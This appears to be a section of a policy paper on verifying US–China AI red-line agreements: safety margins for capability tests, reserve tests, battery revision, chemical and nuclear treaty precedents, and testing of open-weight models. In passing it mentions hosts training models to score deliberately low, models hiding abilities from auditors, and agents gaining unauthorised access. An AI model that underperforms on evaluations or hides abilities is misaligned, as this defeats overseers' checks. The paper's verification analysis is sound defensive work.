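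The remaining risk would matter more to the host, because a broken enclave could expose its whole model but only one of the tester's methods. The host would therefore probably insist on keeping the machine in its own building and using chips it trusts. The tester would then have to assume some chance that the host could see its methods, so it might load a clever prompt but withhold its best training recipe.

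## Safety margins, reserve tests and scheduled revision of the battery

Two rival states that can't agree on sealed hardware or open-ended testing can still use a fixed battery and correct for what it misses. They can lower the trigger threshold, keep a few adaptive tests for doubtful results and update the list of methods on a schedule. If a model's weights are public, each state can also test it at home however it likes. Rivals have not tried these corrections together on AI, so the case for them rests on arithmetic, arms-control history and published evaluations by the American and British governments.

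### Setting the trigger below the red line

A safety margin is the distance between the red line and a lower trigger. In section 3's invented example, the elicitation gap reaches a factor of 2.25 after a year, so states that review the battery once a year would divide the 8-hour red line by 2.25 and set the trigger at about 3.6 hours. They should use the year-end gap even for a model tested on the first day, because people will keep finding better ways to use that model before the next review. A model that scores 5 hours on the battery in the first week could already do 7.5-hour tasks, and could do 11-hour tasks a year later.

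The margin works well only if 2.25 is about right. The table shows what a 3.6-hour trigger does if the true gap is different.

| True gap | Longest tasks that a passing model can do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.3 hours | Blocks permitted models between 4.3 and 8 hours |
| 1.5 | 5.3 hours | Blocks permitted models between 5.3 and 8 hours |
| 2.25 | 8.0 hours | Matches the red line |
| 3.0 | 10.7 hours | Passes forbidden models up to 10.7 hours |

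Suppose the true gap is 1.2 and the host has a model that can do 5-hour tasks, which the agreement permits. The battery measures it at about 4.2 hours, which is over the trigger, so the host has to withhold it. If the length of tasks that models can do doubled every six months, a limit of 4.3 hours instead of 8 would delay the host by more than five months. A state delayed that long by false alarms might well leave the agreement.

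The two states need a further margin because luck affects scores. The upper end of METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 3.5 times its standard estimate (section 2). If the whole interval had to fall below a 3.6-hour trigger, as METR's example protocol would require, a model with an interval that wide could score at most about 1 hour and still pass. The states could narrow the interval by including many tasks of around 3 to 4 hours. The running example's 40 tasks all take longer than 8 hours, so they would give little information about a model near the new trigger.

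More frequent reviews allow a smaller margin. The next table assumes that each review brings the gap back to 1.5 and that the gap then grows 1.5-fold a year, as in section 3.

| Time between reviews | Gap just before the next review | Trigger | Longest tasks a passing model can do if the true gap is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 4.8 hours | 5.8 hours |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 4.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
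| 12 months | 2.25 | 3.6 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 24 months | 3.4 | 2.4 hours | 2.8 hours |

With quarterly reviews, the 5-hour model would pass. But even constant review could not raise the trigger above 5.3 hours, because a gap of 1.5 remains on the day of each review. Some of that gap comes from methods that one state knows but won't add to the list.

### Estimating the gap

Each state could measure the gap on its own models. One team would run the battery exactly as written. A second team would have the resources that the agreement assumes an attacker has, such as the five engineers, one month and $100,000 of computing in section 3. If the second team got 6 hours out of a model that the battery measured at 4 hours, the gap would be a factor of 1.5.

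Neither state could simply trust the other's estimate of the gap. A state whose newest model scores 4 hours needs an estimate below 2, because a gap of 2 puts the trigger at exactly 4 hours. It could get a low estimate by assigning a weak second team. A state whose models are well behind would gain from a high estimate, which would hold back its rival without restricting itself for now. States also have a reason to report low estimates to protect their secrets, because reporting a gap of 3 would reveal to a rival that they have methods worth stealing.

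Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, allow a fairer comparison because both states can work on the same model. Each would spend a month on it, and they would divide the better of the two results by the battery's measurement. They should use the better result because the lower one shows only what the weaker team failed to do. If one state doubted the other's result, the other could repeat it on newly drawn tasks inside a sealed machine (section 7). Because the weights are public, the machine would only have to keep the method secret.

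The result may still not apply to the models that matter most. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind leading American models, and newer models sometimes gain more from extra effort (section 3). Starace found that models from different developers depend on their scaffolds to different degrees. The states would therefore need to test several open models, and might then disagree about how to combine the results. If three models showed gaps of 1.3, 1.6 and 2.1, the average would put the trigger at 4.8 hours and the largest at 3.8. Using the largest gap is safer because the agreement is supposed to cover every model.

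The states can also check their forecast of how fast the gap grows. At each review, they could retest an open model from the previous year using the new list of methods. If it scored 3 hours with the old list and 4.8 with the new one, known methods would have improved 1.6-fold in a year, and the states could use that figure to set the next margin. This would leave much less to negotiate, though the figure would not account for methods that each state kept secret.

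Even with a well-chosen margin, the red line may be in the wrong place. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if states can confirm that a model scores below some level on a test, they need a separate analysis to show that the rule addresses the danger they had in mind. For example, a 3.6-hour trigger would not show whether a model helps a novice with many short hacking tasks.

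### Reserve tests for doubtful results

The states could reduce false alarms by treating some scores as inconclusive. A model that scored below 3.6 hours on the battery would pass. One that scored above 8 hours would fail without further testing, because a score checked for cheating and memorised answers is a lower bound on capability. A score in between would lead to a reserve test, in which the tester may improvise for a limited time.

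The reserve test needs its own, smaller margin. Suppose a team with an agreed number of hours and some fine-tuning typically understates a model's capability by a factor of only 1.1, and a pass is valid for six months, during which better methods add another factor of 1.22. The limit would then be 8 ÷ (1.1 × 1.22), or about 5.9 hours. The 5-hour model that the battery measured at 4.2 would pass unless chance produced an unusually high score. A model that can do 8.5-hour tasks might score only 3.8 on the battery, but would score about 7.7 in the reserve test and fail.

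The figure of 1.1 is only a hope, because examiners in section 4's auditing game missed a hidden ability even though they could read the weights. The states could calibrate the reserve team on open models too, but they couldn't be sure it would do as well against a host that was hiding something.

Reserve tests also use secret methods where they are most likely to matter. With section 6's values (a breach worth 100, a method worth 20 and an even chance that the rival already has it), the tester gains from using a secret method only if the method has a more than 10% chance of changing the verdict. That chance is close to zero for a model that scores half an hour, but could easily be 30% for one that scores 4 hours.

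A dishonest host can avoid reserve tests by training its model to score well below 3.6 hours, so the states should also pick some low-scoring models at random for reserve tests. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being picked, a host that submitted five such models a year would have a 41% chance of facing at least one reserve test that year, and 79% over three years.

The score or a random draw should trigger the reserve test, not a request from the other state. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because a demand amounts to a public accusation. With an automatic trigger, neither state has to accuse the other. The agreement also needs a penalty for refusing the test. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could define a refusal to cooperate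 as a procedural violation and presume that it hides a real one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

### Adding new methods without a vote

A fixed battery goes out of date, and a state that benefits from the old one will resist changing it. The two states could agree on rules for revision before either knows whom a change will hurt. Any method published by a cut-off date, say one month before each quarterly review, would join the battery at that review. Any secret method would join at the first review after the tester disclosed it. The battery would not change between reviews.

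A joint technical team would check only whether it could run a new method from its description within the computing budget. It would not need proof that the method works, because the battery's result is the highest score that any listed method achieves, and a useless method can't lower it. But the team would have to use practice tasks to pick the best method for each model. Otherwise each added method would give the model another chance to score well by luck (section 3).

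Testing a long list of methods is expensive. At the settings used in section 2's joint exercise, one method uses up to a billion tokens on 40 tasks, so twenty methods would use up to 20 billion. The team could try all the methods on a few practice tasks and run only the best three in full.

In the ARC-AGI-3 case, OpenAI described its better settings two months before ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores. A quarterly update might have included those settings, depending on the cut-off date, but an annual one could easily have missed them. Only the developer could supply part of that set-up, so the rule would also have to require a host to provide any set-up that its developers had used for their own published scores.

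When the battery updates automatically, a method that one state uses against its rival's model becomes part of the battery and then applies to that state's own models too. A state whose models are close to the trigger would therefore have an extra reason to withhold a strong method.

The states might also allow revision between scheduled dates after a serious incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026), Paul Triolo expects that one likely reason for the two governments to notify each other would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. If the agent's model had recently passed the battery, that would be good evidence that the battery needed changing, and the two states could start a review within weeks.

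### What chemical and nuclear inspectors did when their lists fell behind

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. It also contains lists, called schedules, of particular chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. The ban is like a red line, and the schedules are like a fixed battery of tests.

The schedules left out the Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked in the programme, revealed it in 1992 and published chemical structures in a 2008 book, but the schedules still did not change. Governments may have worried that naming the agents would help others make them, much as a tester worries about exposing a method.

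In March 2018 someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In November 2019 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add Novichoks to its schedules, the first change ever made to them. On the same day they adopted two proposals listing different agents, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

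The general ban softened the effect of the delay. The attack broke the convention even though no schedule named the agent, and members had to declare any Novichoks they held as weapons, listed or not. But routine declarations and inspections of peaceful chemical work depend mainly on the schedules, so until 2020 they gave inspectors little chance of coming across Novichoks. States drafting an AI agreement could get the same protection as the general ban by defining the red line in terms of what a model can do with any affordable method. A host could not then defend a dangerous model by pointing out that it had passed the listed tests.

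Nuclear inspectors had a different problem, since Iraq hid whole buildings from them. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha, a complex they had been visiting for years. They had followed the agreed procedure, which confined them mostly to declared material.

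The IAEA then separated the changes it could make under its existing authority from those that needed new permission. It could start wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material at sites where inspectors already had access. It needed states' consent for wider access to undeclared places, and in 1997 its board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose whether to accept. Iran signed it in 2003 but has never ratified it.

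Two AI powers could therefore save time by giving their joint technical team as much authority as possible at the start, because once the agreement is in force, the state that a new method would hurt can delay its consent. The two states would also need to move much faster than either treaty body did. Six years passed between the discoveries in Iraq and the Additional Protocol, while in the 24-month row of the table above, the trigger has already fallen to 2.4 hours.

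Liu Chong, who directs a research centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, argues that AI is advancing too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. The institute is a Beijing think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, but his view is not an official position. He would replace abstract red lines with a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes. He also wants shared criteria for when an AI system's independence becomes dangerous and when developers should slow or stop training. 최 relayed his argument from the South China Morning Post on 30 September 2026 in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자' 美에 제안* ("China proposes a 'common language of risk' to the US amid the race for AI supremacy").

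His objection applies most strongly to the trigger. If better methods keep appearing, no single test score can mark the same level of danger for long, as the falling triggers in the review table show. The objection applies less to the red line, because a skilled person's 8-hour task will still be an 8-hour task next year. A system that adjusts to risk also needs rules about who adjusts it, or either government could decide that the risk had changed just when its own model was about to fail. The two states might do best to keep the red line fixed, revise the trigger by formula, and use graded responses such as the reserve test.

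### Testing public models at home

A tester that runs a model on its own computers shows the host nothing (section 5). When a developer publishes a model's weights, a rival state can test the model this way without permission, with as many attempts and as much fine-tuning as it likes.

The US government does something similar with Chinese models. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V3.1 and then Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model. It found that GLM-5.2 was about equal to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. That put the model about six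 months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 described in section 4 came two weeks later. According to NIST, Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%. On the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, and TechInformed gives averages of 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Of the two best closed models, one completed the whole attack in six of its ten attempts and the other in seven.

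These reports do not show how much an unrestricted search would find. CAISI chose its tests in advance and used the developer's settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro (section 4), which made its results easier to defend but probably lower than a determined attacker's. CAISI could have tried its best methods on the same weights and kept the results private. A state that did both would learn how far the battery's results fall below those from its best methods on that model.

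Outside testers can reach quite different rankings with another set-up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes results that the Israeli company A Security released on 23 November 2026. The company ran two Chinese open-weight models and five commercial American ones inside its own hacking system, on newly built web applications with planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM 5.3 averaged 86% per run but was the only model to find every flaw at least once across three runs. The best American model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also averaged 86%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse and cost $31.85 per confirmed flaw, compared with $0.81 for DeepSeek's model.

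This is consistent with the government results, because A Security tested different models on a different skill, and the ranking may depend on how well its system suits each model. But both sides would have plenty of evidence to cite in a dispute. In a market, a Chinese developer would advertise the 93%, but under a red-line agreement, Chinese officials would cite Kimi K3's 32% and American officials would cite the 93%.

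Home testing is also one-sided. Liu complains that many of the most advanced American models are closed, and he wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing information about AI risks. China can't run GPT-6 Astra on its own machines, so an agreement based on home tests would examine Chinese models closely but not the leading American ones. China would have good reason to reject it, or to tell its developers to stop publishing weights. A state might reasonably offer access to some closed models in return.

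Home testing also often comes too late, because nobody can recall published weights. If the two states discover a year after a model's release that it can do 9-hour tasks, they can only prepare for attacks that use it. A model that its developer plans to publish therefore needs a larger margin that covers all the years people might use it. If the gap starts at 1.5 and grows 1.5-fold a year, it reaches about 5.1 after three years, which would put the trigger at 1.6 hours. The developer could avoid that limit by keeping the weights private, but the states would then have to rely on the other kinds of test.

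### How the designs compare

Two states could combine several of the designs in the table. The entries are judgements based on the arguments and evidence in this and earlier sections, because no test between rival states exists to check them against.

| Design | What it reveals to the rival | What it misses | Can the host contest the verdict? | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed battery | The tasks, and methods both states were willing to share | Secret and newer methods, and abilities a host has trained its model to hide | Yes, by rerunning every step | Detailed agreement on tasks, budgets and scoring |
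| Battery with a safety margin | The same, plus hints from each state's estimate of the gap | Forbidden models, if the gap is larger than estimated | It can check the score, but may dispute the size of the margin | A credible estimate of the gap and frequent reviews |
| Battery with reserve tests | Some of the tester's better methods, in a few tests | Models trained to score very low, unless the lot picks them | Yes, if it can see the method | A rule that starts the test automatically, and a limit on hours |
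| Battery with automatic updates | Methods already public or disclosed | Methods that are still secret | Yes, by rerunning every step | A joint technical team, and no veto for either state |
| Open adaptive testing | The tester's methods, budget and worries, and much of the model's output | Whatever the team did not think of | Yes, often by arguing that the tester taught the model the skill | Skilled testers, limits on fine-tuning and a willing host |
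| Secret methods disclosed later | The methods, after a delay | Methods the tester considers too valuable to disclose at all | Only after disclosure | Commitments, a protected record of the run and a fixed date |
| Testing in sealed hardware | Little, if the seal holds | What a person would notice in the transcripts, if only the score comes out | Partly, until the tester discloses the method | Chips that both states trust |
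| Home tests of public models | Nothing, unless the tester publishes | Every model with private weights | It can rerun published tests, but not secret ones | Developers who publish their weights |
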